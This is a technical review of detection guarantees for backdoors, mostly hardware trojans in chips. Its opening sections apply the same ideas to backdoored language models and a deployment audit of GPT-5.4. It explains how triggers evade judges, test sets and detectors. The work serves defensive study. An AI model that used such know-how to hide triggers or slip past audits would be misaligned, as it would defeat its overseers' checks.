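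*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a single prompt leads to a harmful answer. The judge of harm can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Harm is defined as whatever the judge flags, so the guarantee doesn't cover a payload that the judge doesn't recognise. Medicine has a similar problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

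False alarms can increase the number of tests an auditor needs by more than missed payloads do. Suppose the judge flags every triggered answer, but also 1% of a clean model's answers, as a code scanner might. A trigger in 0.1% of inputs then raises the expected number of flags in 3,000 tests from 30 to about 33, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The auditor needs roughly 115,000 tests to catch the trigger 95% of the time with a 5% risk of accusing a clean model. The auditor also has to know that the clean rate is exactly 1%, which in practice requires a trusted reference.

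### Trying every trigger

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a distribution can try every trigger up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000 one-token triggers, 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion triples. At 1,000 queries a second, the single tokens take 50 seconds, the pairs 29 days and the triples about 4,000 years.

These figures assume one query per candidate. If the trigger works only half the time, the auditor must query each candidate five times for at least a 95% chance of seeing the payload. The surrounding text may also matter, since a token that sets off the payload at the start of a question may do nothing in the middle of a poem. Putting many candidates into one prompt saves queries, but only if the trigger fires regardless of the text around it.

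Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the planted behavior, so testing single tokens might expose a longer trigger. But an auditor can't count on this, and a clean search through all 50,000 tokens rules out only the triggers for which one token is enough.

### Covering arrays

Chip testers found a way to cover short triggers with far fewer tests than there are triggers, because one test input contains many combinations of values at once. For example, if a circuit has three input bits and the trigger depends on any two of them, there are twelve possible triggers, such as "the first bit is 1 and the third is 0". The four inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 activate all twelve, since every pair of positions takes all four combinations of values somewhere in the list.

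A test set with this property is called a covering array. An array of strength $t$ contains every combination of values at any $t$ positions, so it is certain to activate any trigger that depends on at most $t$ inputs of a single test. Software testers were already using covering arrays to find bugs caused by particular combinations of settings when Paris Kitsos, Dimitris Simos and colleagues applied them to hardware trojans in a circuit that runs the standard encryption algorithm AES with a 128-bit key.

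*Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos) simulates an AES circuit containing trojans with triggers two to eight bits long. In the example design, the trigger reads eight bits of the key, and the payload is a single gate that swaps encryption and decryption, making the output useless. The defender treats the circuit as a black box and compares its outputs with those of a trusted implementation, such as a software version of AES. The table gives the size of each test set, the number of bit patterns it covers, and how often it activated a trojan whose trigger length equalled the test set's strength and one whose trigger was always eight bits long.

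| Strength $t$ | Tests | Patterns of length $t$ | Activations, trojan of length $t$ | Activations, trojan of length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 32,512 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 | 2.7 million | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 112 | 171 million | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 252 | 8.5 billion | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 720 | 347 billion | 21 | 7 |
| 7 | 2,462 | 12 trillion | 23 | 10 |
| 8 | 17,544 | 366 trillion | 67 | 67 |

The guarantee held in every case. Test sets of strength six and seven also activated all the eight-bit trojans tested, although this was not mathematically guaranteed. The strength-eight set activated the trojan between 159 and 216 times, depending on which eight bits all had to be ones to trigger it. An earlier construction needed 11,009,376 tests for the same coverage at strength eight (Simos, 2015, *Combinatorial Security Testing*).

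Random inputs activated particular trojans about as well as the array did, which the sampling bound predicts. A trigger that fixes eight bits occurs in one random input out of 256, so about 766 random tests will hit it with 95% probability. Random testing falls short when the defender wants to cover every trigger. Eleven random inputs missed 1,649 of the 32,512 two-bit patterns, and 720 missed about 4.3 million six-bit patterns. Voyiatzis and colleagues could not count the missing patterns beyond six bits. The array guarantees full coverage, but at eight bits its advantage must be very small, because the chance that 17,544 truly random inputs miss even one of the 366 trillion patterns is far below one in a trillion.

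Once some tests have failed, the defender can also work out which bits activate the trojan. Any pattern that occurs in a test with a correct output cannot be the trigger, which quickly rules out candidates. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a method guaranteed, under specific assumptions, to locate every trigger of up to eight bits in the AES circuit, provided the trigger depends only on the current input.

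The guarantee stops at eight-bit triggers. In *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses*, Simos, Kampel and Kitsos (2022) argue that established hardware tests can be used beyond some length, because a longer trigger needs more gates, which makes the added circuitry easier to notice. Voyiatzis and colleagues leave open whether eight bits is long enough for that. The guarantee also doesn't cover triggers that wait for a sequence of inputs or for a counter to run out.

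Much of the reduction in tests disappears when the inputs are words. A covering array needs at least $v^t$ tests, where $v$ is the number of values each input can take and $t$ is the number of inputs in each combination. For pairs of bits, that minimum is 4. For pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is 2.5 billion. One array can cover many pairs of positions with about as many tests as a single pair needs, but that number still grows with the vocabulary. Chip testers also use heuristics to choose inputs likely to trigger rare signals inside the circuit, but these don't guarantee that every combination is tested.

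### Proofs from the design

A defender who has the design of a circuit can sometimes prove much more. In *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) check the code that describes a circuit before the circuit is manufactured. They consider accelerators (hardware blocks dedicated to one kind of computation) whose result for each input doesn't depend on earlier or later inputs, with encryption blocks as a typical case.

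The method compares the design with itself, so it needs no trusted reference design. Verification software takes two copies, lets each start in any internal state, and then gives both the same inputs. In an accelerator of this kind without a trojan, the results must agree. If the design contains a trojan triggered by a sequence of events, one copy can start in the state where the whole sequence has just happened, while the other copy's trojan is still dormant. The copies then disagree, and the software reports where. Because a starting state can stand for any history, the proof covers trigger sequences of any length. A separate check looks for parts of the circuit that the inputs never influence, where a trojan on a timer could otherwise go undetected.

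Duque Antón and colleagues found the trojans in all 28 benchmark designs they tried, and each step of the proof took between one and three seconds. One trojan activated after four specific 128-bit inputs in a particular order. An inspector of the finished chip would have had $2^{512}$ possible sequences to test. The method produced two false alarms on designs for RSA, another encryption algorithm, and engineers have to examine such cases by hand.

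The guarantee doesn't cover trojans whose trigger is entirely in the current input. Both copies receive the same input, so both trojans activate together and the results match. The paper leaves out three benchmarks of this type. Backdoors in language models are usually of this type too, since their trigger is in the prompt. The proof also applies only to the design, so it doesn't cover a trojan that the foundry adds later.

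### What a detection guarantee has to state

Every detection guarantee from queries covers a stated class of triggers, limits the inputs, and assumes that the auditor can recognise the payload. For the AES circuit, the class is triggers that depend on a single input, the limit is eight bits, and any wrong output counts as the payload. A sampling guarantee replaces the length limit with a distribution and adds a confidence level. For example, an auditor might report, "With 95% confidence, no trigger that works at least half the time, and whose payload our judge catches at least 80% of the time, occurs in more than 0.1% of prompts like these." Here "like these" has to refer to a distribution that someone else could sample from.

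Williams and colleagues published a guarantee of this form, though they were looking for new kinds of misbehaviour in general, not backdoors. Before examining GPT-5.4's behaviour in use, they committed to a threshold. From about 700,000 sampled conversations, they would conclude with 95% confidence that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than 0.00286% of conversations. The simple $3/n$ rule would have given 0.00043%. Their threshold is nearly seven times higher because they did not count on the audit to detect a pattern with fewer than ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once.

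The audit found no new type of problem. This result assumes that the audit catches everything that occurs ten times. The auditors had one encouraging case to support that assumption, a habit of GPT-5.1's that the method would have caught before release. The result covers only the traffic they sampled, which excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

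## Experiments on activating rare triggers in chips

Covering arrays guarantee the activation of short triggers on a circuit's inputs, but an attacker can also connect a trigger to wires deep inside the circuit. Most experiments on logic testing assume that the attacker does this and picks rare signals, meaning internal wires that seldom take a particular value under random inputs. Manufacturers test chips before sale, so a trigger made of common values would probably fire during testing and expose the trojan. A trigger made of rare values can stay dormant through testing and still fire at some point during years of use.

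Suppose a trigger needs four signals to take their rare values at the same moment. If each signal does so for 10% of random input patterns, and the four vary independently, they coincide with probability

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.0001$$

or once in 10,000 patterns. By the $3/n$ rule, about 30,000 random patterns give a 95% chance of firing the trigger at least once, which is not many. With eight such signals the tester needs 300 million patterns, and with twelve, 3 trillion. Real signals are rarely independent, because wires in the same circuit share inputs. Some rare values tend to occur together and others can never do so, and the better test methods exploit this.

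### MERO

In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) proposed the method that most later work uses as its baseline. They start from the clean design of the circuit, a file that lists every gate and the wires between them. They simulate 100,000 random patterns on it and count how often each wire is 0 or 1. If a wire takes one of its values at most 20% of the time (the rarity threshold), they list it as a rare signal. They assume that conventional tests will catch triggers made of more common signals.

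The program then counts how many rare signals take their rare values under each random pattern, and sorts the patterns from highest count to lowest. It goes through the sorted list and flips the bits of each pattern one at a time, keeping a flip only if it brings more rare signals to their rare values. It adds a modified pattern to the test set if the pattern produces the rare value of at least one signal that has taken that value fewer than $N$ times so far. The program stops when every rare signal has taken its rare value $N$ times, or when it runs out of patterns.

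The repetition should produce coincidences. If a trigger combines $q$ independent signals whose rare values have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_q$, the expected number of times the test set activates it is

$$S=c\,N\,p_2\,p_3\cdots p_q$$

where $c$ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With $N=1{,}000$, $c=1$ and four signals at 10%, the formula gives one expected activation. With eight signals it gives one in 10,000, so a value of $N$ that suits short triggers can be hopeless for longer ones.

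Chakraborty and colleagues used $N=1{,}000$ on eight circuits from the ISCAS collections, which are standard academic benchmarks. The eight circuits had about 1,000 to 6,500 wires each. To score the test sets, they built triggers from randomly chosen rare signals and discarded any trigger that no input could activate. They sampled 100,000 trojans for most circuits and 10,000 for the three that contain memory. Trigger coverage is the share of these triggers that a test set activates. Trojan coverage is the share for which the payload also changes an output the tester can see.

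| Test set | Average patterns | Trigger coverage, 2 signals | Trojan coverage, 2 signals | Trigger coverage, 4 signals | Trojan coverage, 4 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing tests | not given | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| Random patterns | 100,000 | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 14,534 | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Manufacturing tests missed four-fifths of the four-signal triggers, which supports the assumption that rare triggers can evade them. MERO's main advantage over random patterns is that its test set is about 85% shorter on average. On two of the eight circuits, the 100,000 random patterns activated more four-signal triggers than MERO's smaller set. Trojan coverage is lower than trigger coverage because other gates can mask the payload's effect before it reaches an output, and MERO does nothing to prevent this.

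Triggers that require several events are harder to activate. In the circuit s15850, Chakraborty and colleagues tested triggers with and without a counter that advances each time two rare values coincide. Without a counter, MERO activated 95.9% of the triggers and random patterns activated 94.2%. With a 32-state counter, the figures fell to 79.8% and 48.6%.

### Activating many rare signals at once

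*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) presents TARMAC, a method that searches for patterns that activate as many rare signals as possible together, whereas MERO activates each signal many times and relies on coincidence to combine them. A single TARMAC pattern activates every trigger made from any combination of the signals it activates.

Their small example has four rare signals, A, B, C and D. One input activates A, B and C together, another activates A and D, and a third activates B and D. No input activates C with D, or A, B and D all at once, so no signal can be added to any of these three groups. Three patterns, one for each group, therefore activate every trigger that an attacker could build from these signals. Lyu and Mishra prove that, in general, one pattern for each group that cannot be extended activates every possible trigger made from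 the listed signals, and that no smaller test set can.

The proof doesn't scale to large circuits, since the number of groups can grow as fast as $3^{n/3}$ for $n$ signals, which could mean about $7\times10^{23}$ groups for 150 signals. TARMAC therefore builds groups at random. It picks one rare signal, then tries to add others in random order, using a constraint solver to check whether some input still activates them all. When no more signals can be added, the solver supplies the input. This method loses the guarantee, but it tends to work because the groups are often much larger than the triggers. A trigger of eight signals may lie inside many different groups of 200, and an input that activates any one of those groups will also activate the trigger.

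Lyu and Mishra sampled 1,000 eight-signal triggers for each of nine circuits. With the same number of patterns, about 19,700 on average, MERO activated 30.7% of the triggers and TARMAC activated 93.1%. The difference was greatest on a small processor that uses the MIPS instruction set. With 25,042 patterns each and a rarity threshold of 0.5%, MERO activated 0.2% of that processor's triggers and TARMAC activated 95.6%. Eight independent signals at that threshold would all take their rare values at the same time in fewer than one in $10^{18}$ random patterns. TARMAC took about 5 hours to generate its patterns, compared with 76 for MERO.

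In the circuit s35932, by contrast, 100,000 random patterns activated all 1,000 triggers. Rare values occur at most 10% of the time, so if the signals had been independent, random patterns would have activated almost none of the triggers. Many of this circuit's rare signals take their rare values together, so a count of rare signals is a poor guide to how well a trigger is hidden.

Lyu and Mishra also tried nine trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection of infected designs. Patterns generated from the clean designs alone activated eight of the nine trojans. One of the eight had 14 trigger signals, five of which were not rare by the tester's threshold. These trojans are a better test than triggers sampled from the tester's own list, but not a fully independent one, since six of the nine came from an insertion tool that Mishra had helped develop.

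### Letting a program learn which patterns to try

Several groups then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. In 2021, Zhixin Pan and Prabhat Mishra introduced TGRL, which generates patterns by flipping bits with learned probabilities. It scores each pattern by how rare the signals it activates are and how easily a tester can control and observe those signals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AdaTest* (2022) that TGRL isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it doesn't make a sequence of decisions.

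AdaTest builds a test set in rounds. Each round produces 200 candidate patterns and keeps the 80 with the highest scores. A pattern scores well if it activates rare signals that have not yet reached a target of 20 activations, if those signals are easy to control and observe, and if it puts the circuit in a state unlike those that earlier patterns produced. Chen and colleagues tested it on triggers of three signals, with 50 trojans per circuit. On the circuit c5315, AdaTest detected every trojan with 1,300 patterns, while their version of MERO detected half with 9,265. On the circuit seq, AdaTest detected 82% with 3,700 patterns. These counts may make the method look more efficient than it would be in practice, because AdaTest stops as soon as the trojan fires. On a clean chip, no trojan ever fires, so the tester has to continue until some other rule ends the search.

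Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *DETERRENT*, return to the idea of large compatible groups and use reinforcement learning to find them. They illustrate the problem with a circuit that has 150 rare signals and a trigger that uses four of them. The number of possible triggers is

$$\binom{150}{4}=20{,}260{,}275$$

so a tester who wrote one pattern per combination would need up to 20 million patterns to guarantee activation. That is an upper limit. A single pattern that activates 50 rare signals at once covers 230,300 of the four-signal combinations, and a well-chosen test set can be far smaller.

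DETERRENT's learning program starts with one rare signal and adds others one at a time. Adding a signal that is compatible with the group earns a reward equal to the square of the group's new size, so the last and hardest additions earn the largest rewards. After up to 12 hours of training, Gohil and colleagues take the largest distinct groups and use a solver to find one pattern for each. The table compares the results on 100 four-signal trojans per circuit.

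| Circuit | Rare signals | Patterns for TARMAC and TGRL | TARMAC coverage | TGRL coverage | Patterns for DETERRENT | DETERRENT coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 43 | 5,306 | 100% | 96% | 8 | 100% |
| c5315 | 165 | 8,066 | 61% | 94% | 1,585 | 99% |
| c6288 | 186 | 3,205 | 100% | 85% | 2,096 | 99% |
| c7552 | 282 | 9,357 | 73% | 71% | 5,910 | 85% |
| MIPS processor | 1,005 | 25,000 | 100% | not tested | 1,304 | 97% |

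Gohil and colleagues also ran TGRL's patterns on three larger ISCAS circuits, where coverage was as low as 5%. Those figures are weak evidence of how well TGRL works, because its patterns had been made for different versions of the circuits, which Gohil and colleagues did not have.

The paper's main result is that DETERRENT needs 169 times fewer patterns on average. Nearly all of that average comes from two of the seven circuits, where the reductions are 663 and 514 times. The median reduction is about 1.6 times. The 663-fold reduction is for c2670, where Gohil and colleagues used 8 patterns for DETERRENT and 5,306 for TARMAC, but Lyu and Mishra had reported that 200 of TARMAC's patterns were enough to activate all their eight-signal triggers in that circuit. The improvement in DETERRENT's coverage on c5315 and c7552 is more convincing than the reduction in its pattern counts.

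### Signals and branches that the tests miss

MERO is designed to activate every rare signal at least $N$ times, but it often doesn't. Lyu and Mishra found that in most of their circuits, it almost never activated some of the rarest signals, while it activated others far more than the required 1,000 times. Flipping single bits improves a random pattern only to a limited extent, so MERO is unlikely to activate a signal if none of the 100,000 starting patterns comes close to doing so. Reaching the target for every signal also isn't always enough to activate the triggers. In c5315, every rare signal took its rare value at least 1,000 times, yet MERO activated only 50.6% of the eight-signal triggers.

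Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, found the same weakness in MERO when they tested it on a module for elliptic-curve cryptography. With a target of 100 activations per signal, MERO never activated about 340 of 1,000 rare signals. They instead used commercial software that engineers already run to find manufacturing faults. Given a possible fault, such as a wire stuck at 0, the software searches for an input that would reveal it. To reveal a wire stuck at its common value, an input has to drive the wire to its rare value, so a tester can use the software to request an activating input for each rare signal. Adding a new constraint each time produces further inputs for the same signal. With this method, about 780 of the 1,000 signals reached all 100 activations, and most of the others came close.

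Jayasena and Mishra also criticise earlier methods for ignoring rare branches, the parts of a design's code that run only under unusual conditions. For example, a branch that requires an eight-bit value to equal 255 runs for only one of the 256 possible values. They add a marker signal to each rare branch, which becomes 1 when the branch runs, and treat the marker like any other rare signal. They tested this on ten infected versions of an AES encryption circuit whose triggers lie in rare branches. After 15 hours on each version, MERO had reached none of the rare branches in eight of them, and 8% and 33% in the other two. The new method reached between 20% and 100%.

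A second version of the method looks for large compatible groups, as TARMAC does. It detected every sampled trojan in seven ISCAS circuits but did less well on complete processors. On two cores with about 353,000 and 498,000 signals, coverage was 59% and 55%, and TARMAC could not run on either. The experiment covered only the 130 rarest signals in each core. At a threshold of 1%, the cores had 9,887 and 19,481 rare signals, excluding wires that look rare only because their value is fixed.

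### What coverage measures

In most of these experiments, the researchers list signals that are rare by their own threshold, combine a few at random, discard the combinations that no input can activate, and report coverage as the share of the rest that their test patterns activate. Coverage of 95% doesn't mean that the tests would catch 95% of trojans, because a real attacker doesn't choose signals at random and may use a different threshold. Some published trojans don't rely on rare signals at all.

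Jayasena and Mishra explain that a higher threshold covers more of the signals an attacker could use, but makes the list longer and test generation slower. Gohil and colleagues found that patterns built for a 14% threshold still activated 99% of triggers sampled at 10%. This is the easier case, since every signal below 10% is also below 14%. They did not report what happens when the attacker uses signals above the tester's threshold.

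The samples are also small, at 100 trojans per circuit. A measured coverage of 97% is compatible with a true value from about 91% to 99%, so the table doesn't show whether TARMAC or DETERRENT is better on the MIPS processor.

The same method can also score very differently in different papers. Chakraborty and colleagues measured trojan coverage of 90.2% for MERO on c2670 with four-signal triggers. Jayasena and Mishra measured 27.6% with triggers of one to six signals, although they used the same 20% threshold, the same $N$ and nearly the same number of rare signals (299 against 297). TARMAC activated 98.8% of eight-signal triggers in c5315 in its inventors' experiment, but only 61% of four-signal triggers when Gohil and colleagues reimplemented it, though shorter triggers should be easier to activate. Differences in the code or in the sampling of triggers probably explain these gaps. Rankings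 are more trustworthy when one team runs all the methods on the same trojans, but that team has usually been comparing its own method with reimplementations of its rivals' methods.

### Designing circuits with fewer rare signals

A designer can also make the tester's job easier by leaving fewer rare signals in the circuit. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra (2023) define the rareness of a signal as the smaller of its probabilities of being 0 and being 1, so a lower number means a rarer signal. A wire that is 1 for 10% of patterns has a rareness of 0.1. An AND gate with two random inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and a second AND gate that combines this output with a new random input outputs 1 an eighth of the time. Long chains of the same kind of gate therefore produce very rare signals.

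Simplifying the logic can remove some rare signals. For example, one circuit computes "A and D and C, or A and B and D", and each half of this expression is true for one in eight random inputs. The equivalent form "A and (D and C, or B and D)" uses less circuitry, and its rarest signal is true for three in sixteen. The choice of algorithm also affects how rare the signals are. Among six designs for a 64-bit adder, the carry-lookahead adder had much rarer signals than the others because some of its paths consisted entirely of one type of gate.

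Jayasena and Mishra compared more and less compact versions of five larger designs, all produced by the synthesis software. The compact versions were 5% to 12% smaller and had 3% to 12% fewer rare signals, meaning those below a threshold of 0.1. On these versions, MERO generated tests 6% to 14% faster and TARMAC 18% to 28% faster. Both also achieved higher coverage on a digital signature circuit, the only design for which the paper reports coverage. These gains are modest. Removing 12% of the rare signals eliminates about 40% of the possible four-signal combinations, but a very large number remain. Compact circuits are desirable anyway, though, whereas an earlier approach that scrambled the logic with a secret key increased circuit area by 32% and reduced performance by 56%.

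### Dependence on the design

All the test generators described so far compute rarity from a readable circuit design. The tester sends patterns to the finished chip and reads only its outputs, but needs the design to choose those patterns. Chen and colleagues assume that the tester has the design and knows the correct output for every pattern. They suggest that a tester without the design could recover it by taking a chip apart and imaging it, but logic testing was supposed to avoid that cost and destruction.

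Most of the experiments also assume access to a scan chain, test circuitry that lets an engineer load values directly into the chip's memory elements and read them back. This gives considerably more access than sending inputs and reading outputs in normal operation. On one of the infected AES circuits, Jayasena and Mishra reached all of the rare branches in about five seconds with a scan chain, compared with 20% after 13 hours without one.

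Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, try to work without the target's design. They consider a buyer of off-the-shelf processors who has the manual but not the circuit. The buyer instead looks for rare events, such as a misaligned memory access or a particular kind of stall, in an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set. The approach assumes that similar processors share many of these events even when their circuits differ.

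Hasan and colleagues found the events by running ordinary benchmark programs on a simulated open-source processor, mor1kx Cappuccino. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to describe what each rare signal does and then to write programs that would activate it. When a program failed to compile, ran too long or missed its event, the system sent the error back to the model, which tried again. They then tested the finished programs on two other processors. On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set, the programs activated 253 of the 304 events that occurred no more than 5% of the time. On PicoRV32, which has a different instruction set and needed translated programs, they activated 86 of 101.

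Most of this coverage concerns single events, which are much easier to activate than the combinations of four or eight signals in earlier experiments. For triggers that require several events in sequence, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic. Hasan and colleagues also excluded signals that never changed while the benchmark programs ran on the reference processor, so some of the rarest behaviour had no test written for it. Their programs didn't depend on the target's design, but measuring coverage required seeing which internal events had occurred. The researchers could do this because both targets were open-source processors running in simulation. A buyer with a sealed chip could run the same programs but couldn't measure how many rare events they had activated.

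## How chip detectors were evaded and what inspectors did next

MERO and TARMAC can expose a trojan only if one of their patterns fires the trigger. An engineer who has the design can also search it for circuitry that looks malicious, without firing the trigger. Researchers began to publish such detectors around 2010. Each detector depended on an assumption about how a trojan must look or behave, and other researchers then showed that several of these assumptions were false.

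### Circuitry that does nothing during tests

Chip companies run many verification tests on a design before they manufacture it, but these tests cover only a tiny fraction of the chip's possible states. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues calculate in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (2010) that a small processor with sixteen 32-bit registers and modest caches has at least $2^{655{,}872}$ possible states. This gives an attacker plenty of room to hide a trigger, but the trojan must not change any output during the tests, or the designers would notice. Hicks and colleagues therefore treated any logic that affects no output during testing as suspicious, a method they called unused circuit identification.

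Their program lists pairs of signals where data flows from one to the other. It then simulates the verification tests and compares the two signals at every step, allowing for delays. If they ever differ, the logic between them changed the value, so the program drops the pair. For each remaining pair, an engineer could replace the logic in between with a plain wire without changing any test result.

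Some of this idle logic is legitimate, so deleting it could break the chip. Hicks and colleagues therefore made the chip raise an alarm whenever the deleted logic would have made a difference, and software then carries out the instruction another way. As a result, a false alarm usually slows the chip down without stopping it. They tested the system on the Leon3 processor with three trojans of their own. It blocked all three attacks, and the processor could keep working after two of them.

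Tests on three home-made trojans are weak evidence about how the method would fare against an attacker who knows it. Hicks and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might, for instance, corrupt the test suite or affect outputs that no test checks. Cynthia Sturton and colleagues found a more basic problem, as *Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2021) recounts. A trojan's logic can affect signals during the tests even though its full trigger condition never occurs, so the outputs are correct and the detector classifies the logic as in use.

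### Inputs that hardly matter

Two later detectors looked at the trigger's structure. FANCI, by Adam Waksman and colleagues, estimates without running tests how often a change in one input to a small piece of logic would change its output. Suppose a circuit checks whether a 32-bit number equals one particular value. Changing one bit changes the result only if the other 31 bits already match, which happens for about one number in two billion. Ordinary logic seldom has inputs with so little influence, so FANCI flags them. VeriTrust, by Jie Zhang and colleagues, looks for inputs that never affect the output during the verification tests.

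FANCI and VeriTrust both examine the logic between one set of memory elements and the next, which is roughly what the circuit does in one clock tick. Zhang and colleagues, who had built VeriTrust, later showed in DeTrust that a trigger can evade both tools if it is spread over several ticks, so that it doesn't look rare in any one of them.

FANCI's users also have to set a threshold for how little influence is suspicious. The 2018 survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* reports that a low threshold can miss trojans and a high one produces many false alarms. It also repeats the claim that FANCI has no false negatives, but its own account of DeTrust contradicts this.

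Other researchers turned to formal verification, in which software proves a property of the design for all inputs. Many of these proofs cover only a fixed number of clock ticks, because each extra tick makes the calculation larger, so they can miss a trojan that fires after the limit. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) showed this on a public AES benchmark, with a trigger that fired after the last tick checked. The paper also found that the technique it criticised raised false alarms even on a very simple circuit.

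Engineers can also use software to prove facts about the flow of information, for example that a secret key can never reach an output pin. Duque Antón and colleagues object that engineers have to specify the forbidden behaviour in advance, so the proof misses payloads that nobody thought of, including leaks through power consumption. Their own method for accelerators needs no such specification and has no time limit.

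### Guarantees for a defined class of trojans

Syed Kamran Haider and colleagues tried to escape this cycle by stating exactly which trojans their detector, HaTCh, would find. They proved that the probability of it missing a trojan in that class is negligible. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2018) lists the conditions. The trojan must have a trigger, must already be in the design before manufacturing, and must deliver its payload through the circuit's normal inputs and outputs. The specification must also predict the circuit's output exactly. Users also set four parameters that describe the trojans to look for, and the guarantee covers only trojans that fit those settings.

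Haider and colleagues wrote the paper because Bhardwaj and Roy had announced a trojan that defeated HaTCh. The trojan leaked a secret key through an output that was supposed to look random. Haider and colleagues first replied that it had no trigger. When Bhardwaj and Roy insisted that it did, Haider and colleagues answered that no specification can exactly predict a random output, so the circuit was outside the class in any case. They are right about the theorem, but this does little to help a buyer whose circuit produces random outputs. They advise such a buyer to test the predictable part separately.

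Trippel and colleagues chose a narrower class of trojans, called ticking timebombs, that move closer to firing the longer a chip runs without a reset. The attacker therefore needs no access to the chip after it is sold. Under their definition, the value that tracks the trojan's progress never repeats and never takes every possible setting before the trojan fires. Their tool, Bomberman, records the values in the design's memory elements during simulated tests. It rules out any element, or group of elements, that repeats a value or takes every possible one, and reports the rest.

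Bomberman's developers planted six kinds of timebomb in four open-source designs, including two processors and an AES circuit. The tool found all six kinds in every design, with a false positive rate below 1.2%, and never took more than 11 minutes on a laptop. By the developers' analysis, none of five earlier defences could handle all six kinds. However, they had devised some of the six themselves and had built the tool around a definition that all six satisfy.

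The definition excludes triggers that wait for particular data. Trippel and colleagues leave these largely to unused circuit identification, FANCI and VeriTrust, which is odd because the same paper explains how researchers evaded all three. Their better argument is that a well-hidden data trigger needs more circuitry than a timebomb, so it is easier to find by physically measuring the finished chip.

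### Trojans that input patterns cannot reach

Long trigger sequences are hard to detect in finished chips as well as in designs. Suppose an event occurs in one of every 1,000 random patterns, so a tester will soon produce it. If the trigger needs the event four times in a row, the chance falls to one in a trillion, and a tester applying a billion patterns a second would wait about 17 minutes on average. If it needs ten in a row, the average wait is about 30 trillion years.

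Testers normally get around long sequences by loading values through the scan chain. Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021), in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, point out that a trojan's own memory elements will not be on the chain, so the tester cannot put the trojan into its final state. Stern and colleagues used this absence to look for trojans. They shone an infrared laser through the back of a chip and mapped every memory element that followed the clock, then sent an alternating pattern through the scan chain and mapped the elements that responded. Any element that appears only on the first map is suspect. The inspection doesn't destroy the chip, and the inspector doesn't need to know what the chip does.

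Some trojans exploit a chip's physical properties instead of its logic. A trigger may depend on temperature or on electrical charge that builds up over time, so no pattern of ones and zeros describes it. Other trojans have a physical payload, such as leaking the chip's key through tiny changes in power consumption. Every output can still be correct, so a tester who compares outputs with the expected ones will find nothing wrong. An attacker can also alter the electrical properties of existing transistors without adding any gates.

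Experts disagree about how well detectors handle the simplest trojans, whose trigger depends only on the circuit's current values. Duque Antón and colleagues write that effective methods exist for these, and that triggers that depend on long sequences are the hard case. Jain and colleagues conclude that efficient and accurate methods are still lacking for both the simplest trojans and those with analogue triggers. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the first group works on readable designs, while the second surveys methods for finished chips.

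### Leaving no room for a trojan

A designer who distrusts the foundry can also try to stop it from adding circuitry. Extra gates need free space on the chip and free paths for their wires, so a tightly packed layout should leave little room for them. Earlier papers had claimed that above a certain density, a trojan would no longer fit.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim in a contest that lasted several months. Four competing blue teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits in a 7 nm technology. A red team of three experts prepared 36 trojans designed to leak secrets, corrupt results or waste power, and tried to insert them. The organisers estimate that the blue teams spent 3,240 hours and the red team 1,080. The hardened layouts had to meet every timing and manufacturing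 rule. Neither side could rely on filler cells, which designers often use to plug gaps but which an attacker can simply remove.

The blue teams made insertion much harder, but none eliminated all the free space. The winning team's layout for a cipher called CAST had no gap of 20 or more adjacent sites, the size the organisers counted as exploitable. The red team still fitted a trojan into it without breaking a manufacturing rule. In its most aggressive mode, the red team's software could place every trojan in every hardened layout.

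Most of those insertions would not have been usable without repair. In an analysis of three teams' layouts, Knechtel and colleagues report that only 1 of 108 insertions broke no rules. After the contest, the red team improved its software and raised that number to 18. An attacker would still have to repair the other 90 before the foundry could be confident of making a working chip. The contest therefore suggests that hardening makes insertion more difficult, but a densely packed layout does not guarantee that the finished chip is clean. The results do not measure detection, because nobody manufactured the chips or tried to detect the trojans in them.

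### Measuring power and timing

Side-channel analysis doesn't require the trigger to fire. An inspector measures a physical quantity, such as the chip's supply current, the delay along its wires, its heat or its electromagnetic emissions, and compares it with a trusted reference. Even a dormant trojan may draw some current, because parts of its trigger switch on and off as the circuit runs.

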